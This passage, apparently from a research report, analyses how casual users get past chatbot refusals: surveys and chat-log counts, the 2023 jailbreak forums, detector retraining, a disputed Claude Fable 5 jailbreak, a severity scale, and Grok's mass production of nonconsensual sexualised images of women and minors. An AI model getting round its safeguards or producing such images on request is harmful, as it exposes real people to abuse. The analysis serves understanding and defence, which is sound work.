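The three figures in the middle do not measure attempts to get past a refusal. The classifiers detect sexual, hateful, violent and similar text. They will flag somebody who insults a system that has refused nothing, and they may well miss somebody who calmly rewords a dangerous request. Zheng and colleagues count any conversation with a flagged user message as a jailbreak "attempt". The classifiers also give different results. The two that Zhao and colleagues used flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both.

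The largest study of this kind has the same problem. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled six collections, including these two public logs, into 2.2 million conversations. About 5% contained toxic user messages, and the study classed all of these as successful or unsuccessful jailbreaks, whatever the user intended. It compared both groups with ordinary conversations on measures such as length, vocabulary and predictability. Only three of 36 comparisons showed at least a small difference.

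Creo and colleagues conclude that real jailbreaks are about as simple as ordinary conversations. They may be right, and this would fit the idea that getting past a safeguard often takes little skill. But if most of the 5% were just rude or sexual messages, those would be about as simple as ordinary conversations too. The researchers also read samples from two hacking-convention exercises and from a website where people shared their wildest chats. Even there, in most conversations people were asking general knowledge questions or finding out what the system could do, rather than attempting a jailbreak.

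### Counting copied jailbreaks

The last row of the table comes closer to measuring how many users try to get past refusals. Zhao and colleagues searched their logs for seven jailbreaks circulating online and counted the internet addresses that had sent each one. The counts add up to 1,297, or 0.6% of all addresses. Some addresses may have sent more than one of the seven, so the number of distinct addresses could be as low as 531.

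This is far below the survey's 25%, partly because the search could find only people who pasted in a known text, while the survey included anybody who had ever pushed back. If both figures are roughly right, most people who try to get past a refusal do it in their own words. However, the two populations differ, and counting addresses is not the same as counting people, because a family may share an address and some users' addresses changed mid-conversation. The websites could also have influenced behaviour in either direction. Visitors to WildChat didn't need an account, so they had none to lose, but they had agreed to let researchers publish what they typed.

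A few people were much more persistent than the others. The most widespread of the seven jailbreaks came from 531 addresses, about four times each, and worked 16% of the time, meaning that a classifier flagged the reply. Another, whose name suggests that it was for writing erotica, came from only 211 addresses, but more than 18 times each, and worked 62% of the time. People may have kept using the second one because it worked, or the keenest users may have been better at finding one that did.

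The classifiers mostly caught sexual content. It accounted for 88.5% of the toxic user messages that one classifier found in WildChat, and it appeared in 62% of the flagged conversations that Zheng and colleagues collected. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents 609 test prompts built from posts on a Korean forum where people shared their own chats with a social chatbot. These users also tried to start intimate or sexual exchanges, as well as testing the chatbot and playing games with it. Grosse and Ebert's list of motives did not include sexual motives, and somebody who wanted erotica could reasonably have ticked either fun or information.

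### Do people stop asking when the system gets stricter?

OpenAI's models became stricter during the period WildChat covers. After an update in late June 2023, the share of toxic replies fell sharply, but Creo and colleagues found that the toxicity of user messages stayed about level. If most of the people sending toxic messages had done so only because toxic replies were easy to get, they should have sent fewer once the replies became tamer.

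This is weak evidence against the idea that such users give up easily. New visitors who had not yet learned that the models had become stricter may have kept arriving, and their first attempts would hide any drop among earlier visitors. Researchers would have to follow the same people before and after the update to find out.

Comparing models on the same website doesn't settle the question either. In the logs that Zheng and colleagues published, 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model, contained a flagged user message, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5. Vicuna-33B was permissive, producing flagged replies in almost as many conversations as it received flagged messages. But a smaller version of Vicuna was nearly as permissive, and only 3% of its conversations contained a flagged user message, so users may not have chosen Vicuna-33B for its permissiveness. Zheng and colleagues also suspect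 that some visitors used scripts to submit large batches of similar messages. A handful of such visitors could have produced much of the difference between the models.

### "Helpers", "trolls" and people with a bad record

Xu and colleagues report that around 30% of participants who talked to BlenderBot held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages. But they set a low threshold, calling a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, so one flagged message was enough in a conversation of fewer than 20. They describe the split as "relatively arbitrary". Paid raters who judged a sample of what people had typed in these conversations called 45% of the messages good and only 23% inappropriate.

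Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) divided users into "helpers" and "trolls" in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, an earlier paper from the same group at Meta. They wanted chatbots to learn from the helpers and ignore the trolls. In their simulations they assumed, rather than measured, an even split between the two groups. In the real BlenderBot data, raters judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate, which comes to about 13% of all messages.

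Ju and colleagues found that software could identify trolls better by looking at everything a person had typed than by judging each message separately, because trolls tend to reoffend. But they treated the "part-time troll", who misbehaves only some of the time, as the typical case. This term seems to describe a curious user better than either of their two main labels. In the British survey, half of those who had tried to get past a refusal had tried only once.

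Even people with a record of bad behaviour online do not all attack chatbots. In the experiments in *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments, to encourage them to reflect on their behaviour. Trolling or hostility occurred in 21% of the conversations. This figure includes swearing and dismissive replies as well as jailbreak attempts, so the share of conversations with jailbreak attempts was at most 21% and probably much lower. In many of the hostile conversations, people gave up and left.

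Public logs do not bring any of these figures up to date. The latest version of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations and addresses in the later data. Its analysis used only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid what looked like non-conversational traffic. Developers could get much better figures from their own records by sampling refusals and checking how many people tried again, what they had asked for, whether the refusal was justified, and whether a later attempt got through.

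### Curiosity, fun and an audience

Researchers can rarely tell from a log why somebody typed a message, so they have mostly studied motives by turning to enthusiasts. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of breaking chatbots, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, software engineers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

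Most of them did it for fun. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described idly wondering whether a model would do something and then getting "trapped for an hour or two". A man who ran a website of jailbreaks told Fortune (2023) that a successful jailbreak felt "like you just unlocked that next level" in a video game.

The games that interviewees described suggest that they often chose a target because it was forbidden. Some tried to get a model to give a drug recipe or ideas for crimes, while others tried to make it explain how to raise the dead or turn the world into paper clips. Since nobody can use instructions for raising the dead, these people wanted to see the system produce the output and cared little about what it said.

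Two studies of the online forum Reddit found that users were similarly playful. In *'Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again'*, Heuser and Vulpius (2026) observed the forums for ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney early in the technology's popularity. They describe jailbreaking as one of three ways early users made the new systems part of their lives, alongside role-play and games of "what if". Users did this together and largely without a purpose in mind.

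*Interrogating AI* (Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng, 2025) examined a random sample of 372 posts from the ChatGPT forum, all made on or before January 9, 2023, and classed 201 of them (54%) as playful. Only 27 posts, or 7% of the sample, involved tricking ChatGPT, mostly to get around its restrictions, while 37 tested what it could do. For example, one user asked whether 27 is a prime number and could not persuade ChatGPT that it isn't. Curious users therefore often test a system's limits in ways that have nothing to do with safeguards.

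The interviewees also liked having an audience. One had posted a comic rewrite of a pop song that about 100,000 people saw. Another, who used to perform improv comedy, saw publishing the results and replying to responses as part of the play. Several had professional reasons, such as wanting to be hired to do this. A stricter safeguard might not deter people who are partly after applause, because getting past it makes a better story. Wortley's warning that hard controls can become a challenge would apply to them, although Inie and colleagues did not test whether stricter safeguards attracted more attempts.

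Apart from the professionals, most of even these enthusiasts estimated that each attempt took them between 15 minutes and an afternoon, or occasionally a day if they planned to write about it. A single session like this is far shorter than Clymer and colleagues' two-week threshold. Ordinary users presumably give up sooner, though someone who spends an afternoon every weekend will eventually put in a lot of time.

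### Worry and irritation

Many of Inie and colleagues' interviewees said they were also worried about the technology. One wanted the public to understand that the head of OpenAI did not have his models under control and that they would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Others hoped that exposing flaws would stop companies from building unsafe products. People tend to give flattering reasons for their hobbies, but some of the interviewees did this for a living, and developers were looking for such people at the time.

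In a few of the posts that Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng collected, irritated users used ChatGPT to complain about the company that made it. One had it write an email to OpenAI explaining how the new filters were damaging its potential. These posts are consistent with Wortley's claim that frustrating controls can provoke people, but they are too few to show that irritation often leads to a jailbreak.

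*Taming Toxic Talk* offers a little more evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how people treat it. Hostility appeared in 29% of conversations in the first wave and 11% in the second, which used different approaches, including a more conversational one. However, the participants may also have differed between waves. These chatbots were also bringing up people's past bad behaviour, which is more annoying than most refusals.

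### Whom the studies of motive miss

Inie and colleagues describe the activity they studied as non-malicious, but their method nearly guaranteed this result. They recruited people who openly shared what they did, and their definition covered only activity that was openly shared. They acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess crimes to them. Their sample also includes few women. They approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview. The study therefore shows that many prominent jailbreakers were not trying to cause harm, but it can't be used to estimate how many jailbreakers were trying to.

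The forum studies missed other people. Ronagh Nikghalb and Cheng replaced any post that had disappeared or was marked not safe for work with the next one. This was reasonable for a study of play, but it would have removed many of the sexual requests that dominate the flagged messages in the chat logs. They also ended their sample at January 9, 2023, the day OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's restrictions, because they wanted to study play under looser rules. The sample therefore leaves out the period when users met more refusals. The novelty that drew many of these early users to ChatGPT has presumably worn off.

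People who only wanted an answer are even harder to find in these studies. Someone who rewords a medical question and gets a useful reply has no reason to post a screenshot, and researchers looking for prominent jailbreakers would not invite them to an interview. In the British survey, at most 82 of the 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal (35%) wanted only information, because 38 of the 120 who wanted information also ticked both of the other motives. If the refusal was a mistake, the developer could have prevented these people's attempts by answering the question the first time.

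## How do jailbreaks reach casual users after a launch?

A user who wants to get past a refusal can reword the request or copy someone else's jailbreak. Finding a jailbreak for a well-guarded model can take an expert months, but copying one takes little skill. Knowing how hard it is to find a jailbreak therefore gives a developer little idea of how hard its safeguards will be to get past once a method is public.

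Shared jailbreaks often leave a blank where users can insert their own request. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) separates the exploit, the wording that defeats the safeguards, from the payload, the forbidden request. A student who wants a cruel poem about a teacher can use the same exploit as a fraudster who wants a phishing email.

In some groups, members specialise further. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines online groups that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and divides members into "Educators", "Genners" and "Promoters". Educators and Genners dominate the thread it followed on the message board 4chan, where people discuss downloadable models and jailbroken general-purpose ones. On Reddit, Promoters, who advertise commercial apps, do most of the sharing.

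Some people don't even have to copy anything. The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the magazine WIRED found a Reddit user who had posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with a fake image. Because the first user asked other people instead of an AI system, they needed no jailbreak and no system could refuse them.

Finding a jailbreak used to be easier. *Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5. Some inexperienced participants succeeded, although experts did better and some novices failed completely. Anthropic says that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 make a successful jailbreak very costly to produce. If so, copying matters more than it did, because amateurs who could once have improvised a jailbreak now have to wait for someone more skilled to publish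 one.

### The jailbreak forums of 2023

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread, though it is now historical. It covers 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from 14 sources, including three Reddit forums, three websites and six groups on Discord, a chat service whose groups people join by invitation.

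The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, and 632 of these (79%) shared only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs did most of the sharing. But 28 accounts shared jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. These 3.5% of the accounts shared about 250 jailbreaks, or as much as 18% of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 in three Discord groups over 250 days, and moved on to newer models as companies released them. Some of the people who posted once had probably copied what they posted, so the number of people who wrote the jailbreaks could be much smaller than 803.

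The study is often cited for its 131 "jailbreak communities", which are groups of similar texts, not groups of people. Software compared every pair of jailbreaks by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, then grouped similar ones. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine jailbreaks. On average, two accounts shared the jailbreaks in one of these small groups, on two sources, over 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

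Shen and colleagues suggest that people copied and adapted the jailbreaks that worked and dropped the rest. If so, casual users mostly saw jailbreaks that others had already tested. Comments on jailbreak posts were often about whether the jailbreak worked, and a website called JailbreakChat let users vote on each one, so a newcomer could take the one at the top of the list.

Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Many ordinary users could have come across a jailbreak long before any website listed it, because one of the Reddit forums was r/ChatGPT, a general forum with 2.3 million accounts, where Shen and colleagues found 176 jailbreaks. The count also starts when a jailbreak first appeared in one of the 14 sources, so it excludes any earlier time when the jailbreak was known only privately.

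The route had changed by the end of the period. From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the jailbreaks, and two of the largest groups appeared only on the website FlowGPT. Some people had also begun to offer a model with a jailbreak already built in, so users didn't have to copy one themselves.

Some jailbreaks spread much more slowly. One group of texts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found Discord members asking each other in comments not to post the jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. The most enthusiastic users therefore had a selfish reason to keep jailbreaks from casual users, since the developer will soon notice a jailbreak that everybody uses.

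Developers did not always notice jailbreaks quickly. The oldest of the five most effective ones had been online for more than 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked less than a tenth of the time, but slightly altered versions of the best ones still worked well. After an update like this, people who only copy jailbreaks have to wait for someone more skilled to supply a new version.

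Much of the collection also isn't very dangerous. Piet and colleagues reread 2,674 of its entries and found that only about a third were jailbreaks a person could reuse for any request. They discarded 1,036 entries from FlowGPT, often long role-play stories for getting explicit content out of a poorly guarded model. This fits the chat logs, in which classifiers mostly flagged sexual requests.

### Where the forums went

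Shen and colleagues found no updates to the website JailbreakChat after May 2023, and nobody maintains it any more. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak lasted longer. It had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that it had more than 229,000 in December 2025, when Reddit banned it without warning. Reddit's notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit.

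PiunikaWeb reports that displaced members were filling up Discord groups and some were moving their jailbreaks to decentralised platforms, which no single company can close. In the same week, users noticed that the social network X had rewritten its terms. From January 15, 2026, X would forbid jailbreaking and could close violators' accounts.

These bans probably make jailbreaks harder to find by accident. Someone who is merely curious can no longer browse a Reddit forum of 229,000 people and has to find an invitation to a smaller group, which may put them off. No study has compared copying before and after the ban. Developers have also lost a forum they could read as easily as anyone else, and they may hear about jailbreaks later if these now stay in private groups for longer.

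### Novice and experienced users

To find out how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, Piet and colleagues needed to know which jailbreaks people were using on each day of 2023. Privacy restrictions kept them from using companies' traffic, so they estimated each jailbreak's daily use from votes on JailbreakChat, using 188 archived copies of the site's data.

Their estimate assumes two kinds of user. Novices want something that works and choose from whatever is well known. Experienced users follow the discussions and choose from whatever is gaining attention. If $v_i$ is the number of upvotes minus downvotes for jailbreak $i$, its weights for the two kinds of user are

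$$\phi_i^{\text{novice}} = \max(v_i,\,0), \qquad \phi_i^{\text{experienced}} = \max\!\left(\frac{dv_i}{dt},\,0\right)$$

and a user picks jailbreak $i$ with probability $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$.

Suppose the site lists an old jailbreak with 900 net votes, which is gaining two a day, and a new one with 100, which is gaining 18 a day. A novice picks the old one nine times out of ten, and an experienced user picks the new one just as often. In this model, both users copy jailbreaks rather than write them, but the experienced user copies new ones sooner.

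Piet and colleagues sampled ten jailbreaks for each day and gave each an even chance of coming from a novice or an experienced user. In the example, the two jailbreaks would then get half the use each. The even split is a guess, because nobody has counted the two kinds of user. If nine in ten users were novices, the old jailbreak would get 82% of the use, and a developer that blocked it would stop most of the copying at once, rather than only half.

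The full dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks, 900 of them from Shen and colleagues' collection, and 19,650 ordinary requests from the WildChat logs. To clean the ordinary requests, Piet and colleagues ran them through a model and read the 1,200 that produced toxic replies. Only 54 of these were jailbreaks, which is further evidence that counting every toxic conversation as a jailbreak attempt greatly overstates the number of attempts.

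A detector trained on the first month of data and not updated afterward missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. At those rates, the number of copied attempts getting past the detector would rise from 200 to 5,500 out of every 100,000, though some of these may still fail on the model.

Regular retraining mostly solved the problem. Each week, Piet and colleagues had the detector label the new requests itself, then retrained it on those labels. When set to wrongly flag one ordinary request in a thousand, it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% for the detector they did not retrain. Retraining once a month worked just as well in the final month of data. The popular jailbreaks of 2023 changed gradually enough that a detector trained on the old ones could catch the new ones.

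These results may be too optimistic. The data date each jailbreak from the day its votes peaked, so they leave out people who used it before then. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or try to evade it, which is reasonable for someone pasting in a popular jailbreak but not for the person who wrote it.

The detector also did badly on unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in its training data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of those that produced harmful replies. A slower method caught 51% and 79%. It extracts the exploit from a suspicious request, combines it with other harmful requests and checks whether the model answers those too. If a skilled person publishes a really new kind of jailbreak, people who copy it may easily get past the detector until the developer adds examples to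 its training data.

### Claims about Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Shortly afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny claimed to have used several AI agents to get useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and posted screenshots. They also posted what they said was the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

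The security researcher Bruce Schneier reported the bypass as fact in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Neither Schneier nor SecurityWeek gives a more exact time, such as 48 hours.

Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all models, and did not disable the separate classifiers that guard against the worst risks. It also said Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and the others contained only general information that was already public. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain truly dangerous content.

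Part of this dispute is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved the word for methods that get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. But a refusal is a safeguard too, and most curious users are trying to get past a refusal. Anthropic's own post three weeks later used the word more loosely, calling the jailbreaks reported by then "minor". The screenshots do not show how much Pliny's method could unblock, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing it down, as a famous jailbreaker does in playing it up.

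Anthropic confirmed the bypass that Amazon's researchers found, which led to the model's withdrawal that month. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Poireault (2026) repeats the figure for the trade press in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

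The number of other bypasses is less clear. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, says that US officials received jailbreak reports from Amazon and several other companies within days of the release. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, wrote that it already had 11 for Fable 5. 0DIN has a commercial interest in that claim, and Anthropic has not confirmed the number. But 0DIN also says that it tests each new model against every jailbreak that has ever worked. If others do the same, they try several years' worth of old jailbreaks on a model the day it launches.

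None of this shows that casual users were getting past Fable 5's classifiers in June. 0DIN rewards people who disclose jailbreaks responsibly, and Amazon's findings went into a report. The public did hear that somebody had apparently done it. A screenshot of a successful jailbreak is what Wortley calls a prompt. It may give people the idea of trying even if it doesn't show them how.

### Four ways to rate a jailbreak

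Anthropic and its critics had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon bypass was, so Anthropic drafted a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It proposed the scale's four criteria on June 30, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a fuller draft in July.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
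| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works for | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily someone can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

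Anthropic adds the four scores to get a provisional level from 0 to 4 on its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, and Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit". Adding the scores suits such a scale because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them, and the harm from a jailbreak depends roughly on how much damage each use can do multiplied by how many people can use it. A sum can't represent multiplication by zero, so Anthropic needs a separate "informational" rating for jailbreaks that offer no capability gain.

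Capability gain and breadth describe what a jailbreak can do, regardless of who uses it. The last two criteria, discoverability and ease of weaponization, describe how hard it is to get a working jailbreak, which largely determines whether jailbreaks reach casual users. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, safeguards work by adding time to a project. Discoverability corresponds to the time it takes to obtain a jailbreak, and ease of weaponization to the time it then takes to make it work. A determined attacker may accept both delays, but someone willing to spend only ten minutes can only use a jailbreak that scores high on both criteria.

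Suppose a specialist takes three months to find a jailbreak that works on the first try. While only the specialist and Anthropic know about it, it scores zero for discoverability, and a curious user has no realistic chance of using it. If the specialist then posts it on a forum, its discoverability score rises to the maximum. Its scores for capability gain and breadth stay the same, because the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. A rating made on the day of the first report can be out of date a day later, so somebody has to watch the forums to know when to revise it.

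The July draft also distinguishes two kinds of expertise. Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models. Curious users usually lack both. They can get output from a jailbreak that scores high for ease, but they may not be able to do any damage with it, because only a hacker might know how to use it.

Anthropic designed these criteria with attackers in mind, and the draft leaves out some of what curious users do. It excludes techniques for revealing a model's system prompt, which Anthropic publishes anyway, so part of Pliny's announcement would not receive a score. Anthropic still linked to the July draft in the system card describing the testing and safeguards for its later 5.1 models.

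## How much harm does casual misuse do?

Some casual misuse is harmless, such as making a chatbot swear or explain how to raise the dead, but the sexualised pictures that people made with Grok around New Year 2026 hurt people. Making them took no jailbreak and almost no effort. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and tell Grok to put the woman in it in a bikini, and the altered picture would appear publicly in the thread.

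### What Grok allowed

xAI had chosen to be more permissive than its rivals. In August 2025 it added a "Spicy Mode" that let people generate adult content on Grok's own website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit. On X, people could generate and edit images for free up to a daily limit, as Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports.

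AI Forensics collected 50,000 requests to Grok and 20,000 of the images it posted on X between December 25 and January 1, without filtering for any kind of content. People wore very little in 53% of the images, and 81% of these people were women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who appeared to be under 18, though not always in minimal clothing. About 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, so an altered picture often appeared under the original. Simple requests worked, so users did not have to get past any safeguard.

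Grok, like Tay, posted in public, so users caused harm as soon as they got the output. Tay's tweets mostly insulted groups, but these pictures humiliated particular women under their own names. Some of the women then had to defend themselves. Researchers at CIR, an organisation that investigates online abuse, found users asking women why they had posted a photo of themselves at all.

The people who did this may not count as curious users. Some may not have planned to hurt anyone, but most of them probably didn't expect the woman to find it funny. "Opportunistic misuse" is a better term for what they did, because it doesn't imply that they were innocent.

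### How the requests multiplied

On December 31, Musk shared Grok-generated pictures of himself in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, about 14 times as many.

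In Wortley's terms, Musk's pictures were both a prompt and a permission, since the platform's owner was treating the whole thing as a joke. But Grok's image feature was also updated at about the same time, in December. Tech Brew (2026) blames that update, and requests to undress people were already rising that month.

Users could get such images from Grok even earlier. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a paper on the technology behind them, cites a May 2025 article in 404 Media with a headline about Grok being willing to "Remove Her Clothes" in public. Over the next seven months, misuse apparently never reached the scale of that January. An improved tool, a famous example and a crowd of users then arrived within about a month of each other, and it's impossible to tell from the counts which mattered most.

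People also learned from one another, because every request and result was public. The Guardian's *Hundreds of nonconsensual AI images being created by Grok on X* describes a sample of about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. Nearly three quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors, and users coached each other on what to type.

CIR's *Grok'd* examines 1,625 requests made in one hour on January 7. More than half contained similar or repeated wording, and dozens were nearly identical. That looks like copying, but CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, which tends to return similar posts. Repeated wording could also come from a few people making the same request many times. CIR reports that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, but it doesn't give their share.

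The number of people behind the 4.4 million images matters a good deal for the threat model, but nobody has published it. AI Forensics found that before X introduced a paywall, verified users (mostly paying subscribers) had made only 22% of the images. The other 78% came from free accounts with a daily limit, so there must have been many of those accounts, although some people will have had more than one.

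### Two million images or three?

The two main estimates of the number of sexualised images differ because they count different things. Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked some of the results by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over the nine days, were sexualised images of women.

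The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted men and children as well. It classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised and scaled this up to about three million sexualised images over 11 days. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

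Neither total is a count of victims. The Center's definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that the Center did not assess the prompts or whether the person had consented. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, noticed that a sizable part of the visible feed came from adult performers who asked Grok to undress pictures of themselves to get attention.

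A third count suggests that the totals are at least the right size. In Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour. (Indicator gives Oh's figure as a total for the whole day, which must be a slip.)

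Conger and colleagues compare this with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for committed makers of fake sexual images. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 videos depicting 3,800 people. In nine days, Grok's users produced about 42 times as many images as the forum had videos. But many of those images showed people in bikinis, while the forum's videos were sexual deepfakes. The forum would still have done more harm if its average video did more than 42 times as much harm as the average Grok image.

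### What happened after each restriction

After widespread condemnation, X first restricted the feature on the night of January 8 to 9, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) quotes Grok's announcement of the change. On January 14, X said it had stopped the account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It said it would also block such images in Grok on X wherever they were illegal.

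Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, but they don't give a figure. The best measurements come from AI Forensics, which found that verified users made nearly all the images after the paywall. By January 13–14, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%.

These two figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose subscribers kept asking for images at the same rate and nobody else subscribed. The paywall would then have cut the number of images by 78%. If the share with minimal clothing also fell from 53% to 10%, the number of such images would have fallen by

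$$1 - \frac{0.22 \times 0.10}{0.53} \approx 96\%$$

A fall close to this size would be strong evidence that most of the misuse was opportunistic. However, we can't clearly attribute it to the two restrictions, because the share had already fallen by the time X announced the second one. X may have been quietly adding filters for several days, which is AI Forensics' interpretation, or the people still using the feature may have wanted different things.

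People could also have got bored. On about January 9, Indicator predicted that the bikini requests would "probably peter out as the trend dissipates". A craze that grew 14-fold in nine days might well have shrunk quickly even if X had done nothing. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need daily counts from before and after each change, or a similar group of users who never faced the restriction. Neither seems to be publicly available.

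The restrictions were also incomplete. Tech Brew reports that people found simple workarounds for the paywall within hours. The day after the second announcement, Matthews (2026) found that free users could still alter images through another route on X. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later got Grok to make sexualised images even after telling it that the people in them had not consented.

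Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where images stayed private unless someone shared them. CIR found that the website required no login. Some users may have moved there, which would lower counts of public posts without ending the misuse. The move may still have reduced the harm, because a picture that a man makes and keeps to himself does less damage than the same picture posted in reply to a woman's own post, although he could still share it later.

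By June 2026, researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters had reduced the undressing of real people, and they had noticed fewer such images on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, which relays WIRED's findings, adds that people on deepfake forums had complained about the filters. WIRED also found dozens of explicit deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. Users often got these by describing indirectly what they wanted. These findings are roughly what one would expect if the restrictions had stopped people who typed one line for a laugh but not those willing to experiment.

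A crowd of casual users does its own harm, but it also attracts the attention that gets a loophole closed. Committed users had expected this. Indicator quotes one who complained in January that too many people were using Grok under women's posts, which would ruin it for everyone, and that it should happen in private groups. Discord members had the same worry about jailbreaks in 2023.

### What regulators asked

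French authorities opened an investigation on January 2, within days of the surge. On January 12, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and the British communications regulator Ofcom opened a formal case against X. California followed on January 14. The European Commission announced another formal investigation on January 26 (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

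The British and European cases are largely about planning. The Commission is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform. Ofcom is considering whether X carried out a suitable risk assessment and whether it protected people from illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and had not yet reached a finding.

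The British law applies to X because users share things there. In February, Ofcom determined that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. CIR calls this a gap because the same image may break the rules on X but not on Grok's website.

IBTimes UK reports that Canada's Privacy Commissioner found xAI in breach of privacy law because it had not put "appropriate safeguards" in place from the outset, and that xAI had not yet shown that its later safeguards worked. AI Forensics makes a similar argument under European law, that the provider cannot call the misuse unforeseeable when nobody had to circumvent anything. This seems right to me as a matter of common sense, whatever the courts decide, because people had been publicly asking Grok to undress women for months.

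### Dead celebrities and classmates

OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in the United States and Canada at the end of September 2025, had a safeguard that Grok lacked. Living people had to give permission before users could put them into videos through its "cameo" feature. But OpenAI let users depict historical figures without permission, and some made demeaning videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In October, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request.

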